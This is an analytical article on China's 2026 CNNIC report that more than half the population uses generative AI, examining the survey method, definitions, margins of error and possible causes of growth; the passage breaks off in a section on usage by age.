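# China's 2026 report that more than half of its population uses generative AI

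## What the report announced

On 29 September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state-run body that surveys internet use in China, reported that more than 700 million people in the country, over 50% of the population, had used generative AI by the middle of the year. Answering questions was the most common use, at 76.0% of users. CNNIC's policy and international cooperation division presented these figures at the seventh China Internet Infrastructure Resources Conference in Beijing, as part of its *Generative AI Application Development Report (2026)*. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported them in English the same day in *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

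Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. People typically use it through a phone app, by typing or speaking a request. The main Chinese products are Doubao, from TikTok's founder ByteDance, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. Tencent has Yuanbao, Moonshot AI has Kimi, Baidu has Ernie Bot and Alibaba has Qwen. CNNIC's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (Wang 王, Hao 郝 and colleagues, 2025), the previous year's edition of the same report, found that in June 2025, 72.2% of China's generative AI users had used Doubao in the past half year and 62.0% had used DeepSeek. Yuanbao and Kimi had each been used by about 16%. China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025) reported from that edition that more than 90% of users had a domestic model as their first choice. These shares are more than a year old, and the products change quickly.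 iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), a market-research bulletin, lists new models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, Tencent and DeepSeek in a single week of April 2026.

### CNNIC and its two reports

CNNIC conducts internet surveys in addition to running China's national domain, .cn, and allocating IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), according to the World Economic Forum's *China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)*. It was founded in June 1997 by decision of an office of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to CNNIC's *Brand Culture*. It is now a public institution affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Wikipedia's article *China Internet Network Information Center*.

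That ministry also promotes the use of AI in industry, and it set up a 60 billion yuan national AI investment fund with the finance ministry. The division's foreword to the full report, CNNIC's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2026）* (2026), begins with remarks by President Xi Jinping and then describes the past year's government plans for AI in manufacturing, education and consumption. CNNIC is therefore part of a government that would like the number to be high. This doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a good reason to ask how CNNIC arrived at it.

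CNNIC also publishes the *Statistical Report on China's Internet Development*, its longest-running publication on internet use. It has run the survey behind it since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year. The February 2026 edition, CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), covers domain names, 5G base stations, the number of people online, what they do there, small businesses and government websites. In the one chapter of six on generative AI, CNNIC put the number of users in December 2025 at 602 million, or 42.8% of the population. The same division also produces this report, as China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) noted, and in the foreword it thanks the industry ministry, the National Bureau of Statistics and the Communist Youth League for guidance and help.

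The AI report is annual and covers only AI. An edition by 王, 郝 and colleagues (2024), *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）*, came out in November 2024, and another followed in October 2025. CNNIC divides the report into four parts: how widely the public uses AI, the state of the industry, typical applications, and surrounding conditions such as policy and finance. Its stated audience is government departments, industry bodies, experts and the general public.

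Much of the AI report is a digest of other people's material. In the 2025 edition, the chapter on users fills eight of more than fifty pages. The rest covers topics from potato irrigation in Gansu to American search advertising, and much of it is footnoted to news stories, company announcements and ministry websites. The main figures in the user chapter come from the June 2025 round of the survey behind the Statistical Report, not from a survey run for the AI report. A few pages on children use a separate survey from September 2024.

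This is less certain for 2026. The fullest news account, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) from the state broadcaster's CCTV News (央视新闻), credits the findings to the "latest survey data" without naming the survey. The 2026 edition keeps the four-part plan, so the old arrangement probably still applies.

### What "user" and "penetration rate" mean

CNNIC counts someone as a generative AI user if they have used a generative AI product or service at least once in the past six months. The penetration rate is the share of mainland China's whole population who are users, as 王 and colleagues explained in a footnote to the 2025 edition. Neither Xinhua nor CCTV News gave a definition with the new figure, but there is no sign that CNNIC has changed its definition.

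One question to a chatbot in six months is enough to make a person a user. But the percentage is a share of the whole population, including infants and the 279 million people who, by CNNIC's count, were not online in December 2025, which makes 50% harder to reach. As a share of the 1.125 billion people who were online, 700 million users would be about 62%. China's 50% is therefore not directly comparable with foreign figures for adults or internet users.

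The total also refers to people rather than accounts, which are far more numerous. By July 2025, Chinese apps built on large AI models had a combined total of more than 3.1 billion individual registrations, over twice the country's population. CNNIC put the number of users a month earlier at 515 million, or about six registrations per user. One person can sign up for several apps, and may never return after signing up. Companies' registered-user figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people use AI.

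A month after the release, 人民邮电报 (the People's Posts and Telecommunications News) published *7亿用户之后* ("After 700 million users", 2026). Drawing on the theory of how innovations spread, *7亿用户之后* argued that mainstream society has accepted a technology once 50% of people use it, and that generative AI has moved from a trial period to one of regular use and even dependence. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because the figure includes everyone who used generative AI at least once in six months, whether they depend on it or only tried it. Separating the two groups would require data on how often people use AI.

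### The rest of the report

Most of CNNIC's announcement covered computing capacity, industry, investment and consumer devices rather than the number of users. China's computing capacity for AI reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). The first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely from Chinese technology went into service. More than 30% of manufacturers above the official size threshold now use AI. Investors made 1,255 AI-related deals in the first half of 2026, worth about 250 billion yuan. CNNIC also expects Chinese firms to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Among internet users, 38.7% had bought a smart device online in the past half year.

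央视新闻 reported that the half-year's deals came to 78.0% of the number for all of 2025 and 182.0% of the value. Investors were therefore making deals faster than the year before, and the average deal was about 2.3 times as large, at roughly 200 million yuan against 85 million. The computing figure implies that capacity nearly tripled from about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. Capacity is a measure of supply, though, and companies use it to train models and serve business customers as well as to answer the public's questions.

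The figure for smart devices is weaker evidence of consumers' appetite for intelligent technology than Xinhua suggested. The category includes smartphones and tablets, which 18.2% of internet users had bought, and wearables such as smart watches, which 20.2% had bought. Many people replace their phones for reasons unrelated to AI. The figure is also a percentage of internet users, while the 50% is a percentage of the whole population and the 76.0% is a percentage of generative AI users.

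The 30% figure for manufacturing covers AI technology in general, including older systems such as software that inspects parts for defects. A factory can therefore be included even if nobody there has used a chatbot. The figure is also a share of firms rather than workers, so a firm with one AI system on one production line counts as much as a firm that uses AI everywhere.

### An estimate, in the Chinese text

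Xinhua's Chinese story, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* by 王 (2026), introduces the total of 700 million users with the phrase 据测算, "according to calculations" or, more loosely, "by estimate". This 王 is a Xinhua reporter, not the Wang who wrote for CNNIC. The phrase also appears in an earlier, shorter version by the same reporter, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* by 王 (2026), which the website of China's *Science and Technology Daily* carried that afternoon. Xinhua's English version omits the phrase and reports that users surpassed 700 million by the end of June. CCTV News also left it out.

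The two or three characters may matter very little. Every national total from a sample survey is an estimate, since the surveyors question some thousands of people and scale the answer up to 1.4 billion. The reporter may only have been careful.

One reason to take the phrase more seriously is that the new figures are round. In February, Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave 602 million users and a rate of 42.8%, and for June 2025 CNNIC had published 515 million and 36.5%. The new announcement gave only two thresholds, "over 700 million" and "over 50%". CNNIC's counts of people online and offline in December 2025 add up to a population of 1.404 billion, half of which is 702 million. If both statements are true and the population has barely changed since, the total is at least 702 million, but how far above that is unknown.

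The other reason is how CNNIC uses the word. The February Statistical Report gives the survey as the source for its charts of internet users, but gives the division's own 测算 (calculations) as the source for a chart of the hours at which people use different kinds of app. If the reporter took the word from CNNIC with that meaning, the division would have calculated the 700 million, perhaps by projecting from an earlier round or by combining survey answers with other data. This is weak evidence, because both texts with the phrase come from one reporter and neither explains the calculation.

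Unlike the total, the 76.0% figure for users who ask AI questions is probably a simple percentage of those who answered a survey question. It is given to one decimal place, as are the shares for other uses, and no account calls it an estimate. The headline may therefore combine a survey result with a calculated total, and an error in the total would not necessarily affect the percentage.

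## How the official survey counts AI users

CNNIC counted AI users through telephone interviews up to December 2025, when it found 602 million. It describes the method in an appendix to its February 2026 Statistical Report, and gave almost the same description in the June 2025 edition, *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), and the December 2024 edition, *第 55 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*.

### The telephone survey

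The survey covers people aged six and over in mainland China who have a mobile phone, or a landline at home or in a dormitory. CNNIC samples mobile numbers and landlines separately because each misses some people the other reaches. It draws a separate sample in each of the 31 provinces, regions and municipalities, and divides each province's interviews among its cities in proportion to their populations.

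To pick mobile numbers, CNNIC takes every prefix in use in a city and adds four random digits. It then shuffles the numbers, and interviewers call them in that order using a computer system. They call landlines in the same way but interview only households. Random dialling can reach anyone with a phone, including people who never go online. An online questionnaire would miss those people and so overstate AI use.

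Respondents never match the population exactly, so CNNIC weights their answers. If women over 60 made up 10% of a province but only 5% of its respondents, each of their answers would count double. CNNIC weights on several characteristics at once, using the latest figures from the provincial statistics bureaus. Those figures are annual and the survey runs twice a year, but populations change too slowly for that to matter much.

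It matters more that CNNIC doesn't say which characteristics it uses to weight the sample, especially whether they include education. In December 2024, CNNIC found that 47.0% of internet users with a college education used generative AI, against 12.1% of those who had left school after junior secondary. A sample of internet users with five percentage points too many of the first group and five too few of the second would overstate AI use by about 1.7 points unless the weights corrected for education.

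People without any phone are a smaller problem. CNNIC studied them at the end of 2005, found few internet users among them and has ignored them since. The study is old, but leaving them out is probably still safe. CNNIC put mobile phone ownership at 99.1% for December 2024, based on phone companies' customer data rather than its own calls.

The appendix omits the number of interviews, the share of people called who agreed to answer, and the questionnaire. Under the heading for sample size, CNNIC lists only the regions the survey covers.

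### The figures for mid-2026

The 700 million figure may not come from this survey. CNNIC doesn't describe a survey method in the foreword to the 2026 AI report, and neither do the news accounts.

The report's figures for what people do with AI almost certainly come from CNNIC's December 2025 survey. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the report on 13 October 2026 and wrote that 76.0% of users ask AI questions, 47.8% use it for pictures or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, minutes or slides. CNNIC had published the same four percentages in February, from the December survey. Even if nobody's habits had changed since then, a new survey of some 10,000 AI users would have had only about a 6% chance of reproducing any given one of them to the decimal, and all four match. The 76.0% in the September announcement therefore describes the 602 million users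 of December 2025.

The total could still come from a new survey round. One figure in the 2026 report differs from December's. The share of internet users who had bought a smart device online in the past half year was 38.7%, compared with 39.4% in December. CNNIC may have asked some questions again in 2026 or only changed the list of devices. But if it had a full June round, it is odd that it didn't use the new answers about AI, as it had used the June 2025 answers for the 2025 edition.

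It seems more likely that CNNIC worked out the total another way, which would also explain the phrase "by estimate" in Xinhua's Chinese story. CNNIC had other data it could use. Wang reported in the same story that the number of times people used general AI assistants and AI office tools had more than doubled in a year, and that count probably comes from app records.

If the total is a projection, the "over half" claim is fragile, because two equally simple assumptions about growth put China on opposite sides of the halfway mark. The number of users rose from 515 million in June 2025 to 602 million in December, a gain of 87 million, or 16.9%. Adding another 87 million gives 689 million, or 49% of the population. Adding another 16.9% gives 704 million, or 50.1%, which fits both thresholds that CNNIC announced. There is no evidence that CNNIC made either calculation.

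### Who counts as a user

For the December figure, CNNIC counted anyone who had used generative AI at least once in the past half year, as it usually does. It defines generative AI broadly, noting that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are only one type.

Few people would know whether they had used "generative AI". In the 2024 edition of the AI report, 王 and colleagues explained that CNNIC's interviewers gave examples of products, such as ChatGPT, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, instead of using the technical term. This makes the question easier to answer, but the result depends on which names people hear. CNNIC gives no such detail for December 2025.

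Someone who asked Doubao a single question in March 2026 and never opened it again would count as a user in a survey at the end of June, because March falls within the previous six months. That person would count as much as someone who uses Doubao every day, but would no longer be counted by December. The count also depends on people's memory. Some will have forgotten the question by June, which lowers the count, and others will report something they did the previous autumn as if it were more recent, which raises it. Nobody outside CNNIC can tell which error is larger.

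An AI summary above search results is harder to classify. Someone who reads one has arguably used a generative AI service, but probably wouldn't say so to an interviewer who asks about ChatGPT or Ernie Bot. CNNIC counted 782 million search engine users in December 2025, so at least 180 million people used a search engine without counting as AI users. CNNIC also reports that Baidu told investors AI-generated content appeared on 35% of its mobile results pages in April 2025, up from 22% in January. Many of the 180 million must have seen some of it, so the official total is too low if the definition is read literally.

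The survey counts people who use phone assistants as AI users. In December, 41.4% of AI users had used the assistant built into their phone or other mobile device, and 22.8% had used an AI plug-in inside another app. But a person who tells a phone to set an alarm may be using older voice technology that generates nothing, and has no way of knowing. CNNIC doesn't publish the number of people who used only a phone assistant, but it can't be more than 14% of users, or about 84 million people in December, because 86.0% had used a standalone AI app.

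If the same proportion of users had used a standalone app in mid-2026, they numbered only about 604 million, or 43% of the population. The total exceeds half the population only if it also includes people who reach AI some other way. Most of them probably should count, since using DeepSeek through its website is no different from using its app, but this group also includes the people who set alarms.

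A child aged six or older who does homework with Doubao on a parent's phone counts as a user, because the definition depends on use, not on who owns the phone. The survey may miss such children, since a call to a mobile reaches whoever carries it, and CNNIC doesn't explain whether interviewers ask to speak to a child or let the parent answer. It does get data on young children somehow, because it reports that 4.2% of internet users are aged six to ten. A five-year-old who talks to the same app isn't counted as a user, but is still part of the population.

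The way CNNIC reaches children has a large effect on the total. In June 2025, 33.8% of AI users were 19 or younger, or about 174 million people. In December the share was 26.4%, or about 159 million. The number of young users seems to have fallen by 15 million in six months, while the total rose by 87 million. That fall is nearly twice what chance alone would readily produce. It seems more likely that the two rounds reached children differently than that children tried DeepSeek in the spring and lost interest, because AI was spreading in every other age group.

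### The choice of denominator

CNNIC divides the number of users by the entire population of mainland China, although it interviews only people aged six or older. Of the 279 million people not online in December 2025, 216 million were six or older and 63 million were younger. Excluding the children under six reduces the population from 1.404 billion to 1.341 billion. The table shows how this changes the rate, using 702 million users for mid-2026, the smallest total that fits the announcement.

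| Users as a share of | People | December 2025 (602 million users) | Mid-2026 (702 million users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,404 million | 43% | 50% |
| People aged six and over | 1,341 million | 45% | 52% |
| Internet users | 1,125 million | 53% | 62% |

When China passed the halfway mark therefore depends on whether the share is of the whole population or of internet users. Among internet users, it rose from 46% in June 2025 to 53% in December, nine months before the announcement.

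Journalists sometimes confuse the share of internet users with the share of the whole population. Huanqiu's *5.15亿用户超九成选择国产大模型,中国AI产业迈入应用新阶段* (2025), a Chinese news report on the previous year's edition, gave the 515 million users in June 2025 as 36.5% of internet users, but they were 36.5% of the whole population. The correct share of internet users was about nine percentage points higher.

The whole population is a better base than the online population, both because it is the hardest base on which to reach 50% and because the statistics bureaus know its size fairly well. CNNIC gives two very different figures for how many people in China are online. Its survey put internet penetration at 80.1% in December 2025. In a table at the back of the same report, CNNIC gives 91.8% for the share of individuals using the internet, an indicator of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency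 for telecoms. CNNIC says in a note that it took into account how other countries usually report this figure when calculating its own. If both percentages refer to the whole population, they differ by 164 million people. Using the higher figure, 702 million AI users would be about 54% of people online rather than 62%.

### Sampling error

CNNIC gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence for percentages such as the internet penetration rate. If it repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 0.64 points of the true figure, provided only chance made the sample differ from the population.

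The margin of error also allows a rough estimate of the missing sample size. In a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin for a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. At that share, a margin of 0.64 points requires about 23,400 interviews, and the margin of 0.66 points that CNNIC gave for June 2025 requires about 22,000.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a footnote on small businesses, where CNNIC mentions that its June 2025 survey included more than 20,000 company employees. Employees can't have made up nine-tenths of a sample of 22,000 that was also meant to represent children, students, farmers and pensioners. Either the whole sample was much larger, in which case CNNIC's stated error must already allow for the survey's complex design, or CNNIC interviewed many of the employees separately. By December the number of employees had fallen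 to a little over 10,000, yet the stated error was slightly smaller. Separate interviews would best explain this, but that is a guess.

A real survey is usually less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. People in the same place tend to resemble one another, so interviews clustered in a few places provide less information than the same number spread evenly. Weighting also reduces precision, because some respondents count more than others. Statisticians combine these losses in a design effect, the factor by which they multiply the variance. A design effect of 2 makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. CNNIC seems to call people in every city, so clustering should be modest, and weighting probably reduces precision more.

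The next table applies this to the halfway mark, starting from 23,400 interviews. Because the survey covers only people aged six and over, half of China's population is equivalent to 52.3% of the people the survey represents.

| Design effect | Margin of error | Margin in users | Users needed to be clearly over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple random sample) | ±0.64 points | ±9 million | 711 million |
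| 2 | ±0.91 points | ±12 million | 714 million |
| 3 | ±1.11 points | ±15 million | 717 million |

CNNIC announced only that the total was above 700 million, which is too imprecise to show whether the share was clearly more than half. If the total came from a survey like December's, a figure just over 702 million would be statistically indistinguishable from half the population, but chance alone would be unlikely to explain a figure of 720 million.

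### How far to trust the data

Sampling error is probably the smallest of the survey's problems. A better guide to its precision is how much its results change when people's behaviour has changed little. Between June and December 2025, the share of internet users who shopped online fell from 86.9% to 83.2% in the survey, a loss of 39 million shoppers. Those six months included Singles' Day in November, China's biggest online sale. Official figures also show that online retail sales rose 8.6% in 2025 as a whole, so it is hard to believe that 39 million people gave up online shopping.

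The share of internet users who had used ride-hailing was higher every December and lower every June. It was 43.8% in June 2023, then 48.3%, 45.7%, 48.7%, 45.6% and 47.9% in the next five surveys. People may take more rides in the second half of the year, but a swing of tens of millions of users seems more likely to come from a difference between the winter and summer surveys.

Movements of three or four points are five or six times the stated error. If the AI figure is equally unstable, it could be off by around 40 million people, or three percentage points of the whole population, in either direction. This is a rough estimate and not a proper confidence interval, but it suggests that "over 50%" is better read as "around half".

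Non-response could produce errors of this size. Many people don't answer calls from unknown numbers, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that weighting by age or sex can't correct. Suppose one person in ten agrees to an interview, and AI use among the other nine is three percentage points lower. The survey would overstate AI use by 2.7 points, however many people CNNIC called. It could also understate AI use, if busy office workers who use AI all day are more likely to hang up. Without a response rate, it is impossible to say how serious the problem is.

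Respondents may also knowingly misreport their use. The Chinese government promotes AI heavily, and someone who has barely tried it might say yes to seem up to date. Others use it at work or school and would rather not admit it to a stranger. Naming products probably reduces honest confusion, but it can't do much to prevent false answers given out of embarrassment.

*第 52 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2023) says that state authorities decided in 1997 that CNNIC, which publishes the survey, should lead it. It also describes CNNIC as a "faithful recorder" of China's rise as a manufacturing and internet power. The bodies that CNNIC thanks for help with the data in its February 2026 report include the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. They also include Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, and a ByteDance company, all of which belong to groups that sell AI products. Baidu's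 help included the count of web pages. Although there is no sign that any of these companies helped with the interviews, neither they, the regulator nor CNNIC has much interest in a low count of AI users.

Even so, CNNIC publishes some results that must have disappointed its sponsors. The government has spent years moving its services online, but CNNIC reported that the number of people using them fell from 1.004 billion in December 2024 to 940 million a year later. It used to report household internet access as 100%, which was never plausible, and now reports 90.4%. It also chose the denominator that makes AI use look least common. In February it led with the share of the population using generative AI, 42.8%, when it could have announced that most internet users had adopted it.

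CNNIC does emphasize growth over decline. The text of the February report tends to give the yearly change for activities that grew, such as food delivery and gaming, and to omit it for those that shrank, such as online shopping and search. The declines still appear in the tables and charts, which CNNIC would be unlikely to print if it were making up its results. Readers can also find the declines by comparing two editions. The September announcement is harder to check this way because "over 700 million" and "over 50%" are too vague for a useful comparison.

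## How the number of users grew

CNNIC's count of generative AI users nearly tripled in eighteen months, from 249 million in December 2024 to more than 700 million in mid-2026. More than half of the increase came in the first six months.

| Date | Users | Share of population | Gain in the half-year | CNNIC publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | – | Statistical Report, January 2025 |
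| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 266 million | AI report, October 2025 |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 87 million | Statistical Report, February 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | about 100 million or more | AI report, September 2026 |

The gain of 266 million is far too large to be a survey error, even if the survey can be off by about 40 million. Growth clearly slowed after June 2025, but the next two gains, 87 million and about 100 million, are too close to be good evidence that it picked up again in 2026. If CNNIC projected the mid-2026 total from earlier rounds, as seems likely, the last gain only reflects an assumption that growth continued.

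Almost all the new AI users were already online. The number of internet users rose by 17 million during 2025, while the number of AI users rose by 353 million.

### Children and the surge of early 2025

Much of the slowdown comes from people under 20. In December 2024, CNNIC found that 21.1% of internet users aged 6 to 19 used generative AI, which works out to about 39 million people. The next table compares them with everyone else, using the age shares CNNIC published for each round.

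| Users by age | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or younger | 39 million | 174 million | 159 million |
| 20 or older | 210 million | 341 million | 443 million |

People under 20 accounted for about half of the surge in users in early 2025 and for none of the growth in the following six months. The number of users aged 20 or older grew by 131 million in the first period and by 102 million in the second, a much milder slowdown than in the total number of users.

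The rise among young people is as hard to believe as the fall that followed, because it would mean that AI use went from about a fifth of those online to at least 85% in six months. The later fall suggests that CNNIC reached children differently in June 2025. If so, that month's total was too high, and the figures overstate growth before June and understate it afterward.

The starting figure of 249 million users in December 2024 is also doubtful. CNNIC's usage rates by age add up to that total only if about a quarter of internet users aged 60 or older used AI, compared with 10.7% of those in their fifties. That would be nearly 40 million older people, yet CNNIC counted only 31 million a year later. If the older group had used AI at the same rate as those in their fifties, the total would have been about 226 million. The true starting figure may therefore have been lower, and growth since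 then somewhat greater.

### Whether CNNIC changed the question

CNNIC changed its description of a user between December 2024 and 2025. In the December 2024 report, it counted people who had used generative AI "products" and gave no time limit. In the later rounds, it counted people who had used "products or services" in the past half year. It is unclear whether the survey question also changed.

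Adding services could raise the total by including people who use AI inside products they don't think of as AI, while a six-month limit would lower it by excluding people who had tried a chatbot in 2023 and given up. Neither change is likely to matter much, since most people in China who had ever used generative AI by December 2024 had probably used it recently.

The product names that interviewers read out could matter more. If CNNIC updated its 2024 examples as Doubao and DeepSeek became the most popular products, people who already used Doubao might have said yes for the first time.

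CNNIC reported that 331 million people, 23.5% of the population, had heard of generative AI products in December 2024. Six months later, it reported 515 million users. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 184 million people went from never having heard of such products to using one in half a year. DeepSeek's sudden fame could explain this, but so could a survey question that mentioned more familiar names.

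There is a similar doubt about later growth, because CNNIC published figures on phone assistants for December 2025 but not for December 2024. If interviewers began asking about assistants during 2025, some of that year's growth came from the broader question. The change can't have added more than about 84 million users, the number in December 2025 who hadn't used a standalone AI app. That is much less than the year's growth of 353 million, but almost as much as the growth in the second half of the year.

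### The missing 58th report

A full survey report for June 2026 would settle some of these doubts. CNNIC released its 56th Statistical Report, with figures for June 2025, on 21 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025). On that schedule, the 58th edition would have come out around July 2026, but there is no sign of it.

Other official publications were still using the December figure in the autumn. On 4 November 2026, five weeks after CNNIC's announcement, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a state research institute, released its annual report on China's internet. It put the number of generative AI users at 602 million at the end of 2025, as 欧阳 (2026) reported in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿*. The academy wasn't limiting itself to 2025 data, since it used June 2026 figures for the number of registered AI services.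 It may have finished writing before CNNIC's announcement, or it may have preferred the latest figure based on a published survey.

Official reports reuse one another's figures, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, reported in June 2026 that 457 million people used AI to answer questions and 288 million used it for pictures or video, according to Xinhua's *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布* (2026). These are CNNIC's December percentages multiplied by 602 million. The same report put the share of AI users under 40 at 74.6%. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* shows that this was CNNIC's figure for June 2025. By December the share had fallen to 69.7%.

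### What could have caused the growth

DeepSeek is the explanation that best fits the timing of the surge. The company released its R1 model and a free app in January 2025, just after the period covered by CNNIC's December survey. By June, about 319 million people, or 62.0% of AI users, had used DeepSeek. At least 70 million of them must have started using AI after December, when there were only 249 million users in total, and the real number is probably much higher.

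That doesn't show that DeepSeek brought them in. Doubao had even more users in June, about 372 million, and many newcomers may have started there. Some may have become curious about AI because of news about DeepSeek, while others may have started for unrelated reasons. CNNIC's chapters on AI users for December 2024 and December 2025 give no figures on when or why people began, which would be needed to tell these groups apart.

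Price is a weaker explanation. Free apps surely made it easier for hundreds of millions of people to try AI, but Doubao and several of its rivals were already free in 2024, before growth took off, so price doesn't explain the timing.

The number of available products has not tracked the number of users. Companies must register generative AI services for the public with the Cyberspace Administration, which had registered 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025. The total reached 538 by August, according to TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million doubling in H1 2025* (2025), then 748 in December and 924 in June 2026. Registrations came fastest between August and December 2025, after growth in users had slowed. Most people seem to have chosen from a few famous apps, so each additional chatbot probably brought in very few new users.

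AI built into phones and existing apps is more plausible as a steady influence than as the cause of a sudden jump. CNNIC itself credits phone assistants with a large part in spreading generative AI. But figures from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, suggest that standalone apps grew much faster in the year to June 2026. 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, gave these numbers:

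| Type of AI product | Monthly users, June 2026 | Change in a year | Implied users, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | 499 million | +85.4% | 269 million |
| Phone makers' AI apps | 755 million | +14.0% | 662 million |

The use of AI plug-ins inside other apps fell by 7.9% over the same year, so they are unlikely to have driven that year's growth. Phone makers' AI apps had about 662 million monthly users in June 2025, when CNNIC counted only 515 million AI users of any kind. Many people evidently used an assistant on their phone without telling an interviewer that they used generative AI. The number of people with AI on their phones is therefore a poor guide to how many users the survey will count.

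Some people also seem to have moved from search engines to AI. The number of search engine users fell from 878 million to 782 million during 2025, a much larger change than is usual in the survey. CNNIC attributes the drop partly to AI search products, and 杨 reported that search engines lost users and time per user in the year to June 2026. These figures help to show what AI replaced, but people may have switched for any of the reasons above.

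### The Spring Festival promotions

China's technology companies promoted their AI apps heavily around the Spring Festival, the lunar new year holiday, which fell on 17 February in 2026. The promotions came too late to affect the December 2025 count of 602 million users. They could have contributed to the gain of about 100 million by mid-2026, but CNNIC has published no figures for the months between December and June, so a jump in February would look the same as steady growth over the six months.

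The gain was only about 13 million larger than in the previous half-year, which doesn't suggest a dramatic effect. However, "over 700 million" is only a minimum, and growth might have slowed further without the promotions. If the total is a projection from 2025 data, it can't show any effect of the Spring Festival.

CNNIC's six-month rule would also make the effect of a successful promotion look more lasting than it was, because people who used an AI app only in February, to claim a reward, would still count as users in June but not in December. If promotions did bring in tens of millions of casual users, the next survey should show unusually weak growth or even a fall.

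Other events in the same months may also have added users. In March, engineers in Beijing and Shenzhen helped crowds install OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Tencent later added it to WeChat, China's main messaging app. A consultant told the Associated Press that companies were also setting internal targets for AI use (Chan, 2026, *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI*). Such targets could lead reluctant employees to start using AI, whereas most people who queued to install OpenClaw had probably used a chatbot before. Nobody has published figures that separate these effects from those of the promotions.

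### The AI Plus policy

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to CCTV News, the 2026 AI report treats the plan as the lead policy for a series of ministry measures.

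The policy can't have caused the surge of early 2025, which ended two months before the policy came out. The government had already called for an AI Plus initiative in its 2024 work report, but CNNIC counted only 249 million users at the end of that year. The policy may have helped later by encouraging schools, hospitals and employers to adopt AI. But growth was slower after August 2025 than before, and no one can know how fast it would have been without the policy.

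The targets also cover devices and agents, whereas CNNIC's penetration rate is based on people who have used generative AI. The State Council didn't say what the target percentages are a share of. A phone with AI features might count towards the target even if its owner never uses them, and a person who chats with DeepSeek in a web browser might not be counted.

This vagueness lets officials choose a convenient measure, and CNNIC's count is an obvious candidate. The National Data Administration already cites numbers of AI users as evidence of progress. If officials applied the 70% target to the whole population, China would need about 983 million users, or nearly nine in ten of the people now online. If it added 87 to 100 million users every half-year from mid-2026, it would have between 963 million and just over a billion by the end of 2027. Because that range includes the target, whether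 China met it could depend on whether phone assistants and one-time users counted.

There is good reason to think this incentive hasn't shaped the count so far. CNNIC already used a six-month period to define an internet user before AI Plus existed, so it was natural to apply the same rule to AI. A generous count now also makes later growth harder to show. The strongest evidence is that CNNIC calculates the rate as a share of the whole population, the base that gives the lowest figure.

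The incentive is more likely to affect what officials decide to count in 2027 than what CNNIC counted in 2025. A switch from counting people to counting devices, or from reporting a share of the whole population to reporting a share of internet users, would be a reason for suspicion.

### Three people who use AI

Press reports suggest why people take up AI, which CNNIC's totals don't show. Chan described Sun Lei, a 41-year-old human resources manager who was one of about 50 people waiting outside a Beijing technology company for help installing OpenClaw. She hoped it would help her find and screen job applicants, and said she was "worried about falling behind in technological developments". Jason Tong, a 64-year-old retiree in Shanghai, asks Doubao and Kimi everyday questions. In March he also joined a service that monitors his blood glucose and uses AI to give him health advice.

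Sun's worry is a motive that wouldn't show up in a list of features or prices, and it could help explain why publicity about AI brings in users. Tong's habits better fit the October 2025 statement by CNNIC's director, Liu Yulin, that China was moving from trying AI to using it every day. But Tong, a former IT engineer, has used chatbots since they first came out. He was probably already among the 249 million users of December 2024, so his case doesn't explain the growth since then.

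A third person in the story, Zhao Yikang, used an AI tool to build a website for his planned photography business in ten minutes, for less than 5 yuan. He is a student in Macao, which CNNIC's survey doesn't cover. Reporters look for people with something interesting to say about AI, so their stories rarely include people who have barely used it. CNNIC's count includes such people, but the three enthusiasts in this story don't show how many there are.

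## Which groups use AI and which do not

Press accounts of the 2026 AI report don't break the 700 million users down by age, sex, education or occupation, so the latest detailed profile covers the 602 million users in December 2025. CNNIC found that 26.4% of them were 19 or younger and 5.1% were 60 or older. Men made up 50.3% of users. Students were the largest occupational group, at 30.1%. Of all users, 38.6% had a college education, which in China includes three-year vocational colleges.

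### Rates of use by age

These percentages show each group's share of AI users, not how likely a person in that group is to use AI. People in their thirties made up 22.0% of AI users and people in their twenties 21.3%, but far more people in their thirties were online, so a much smaller proportion of them used AI.

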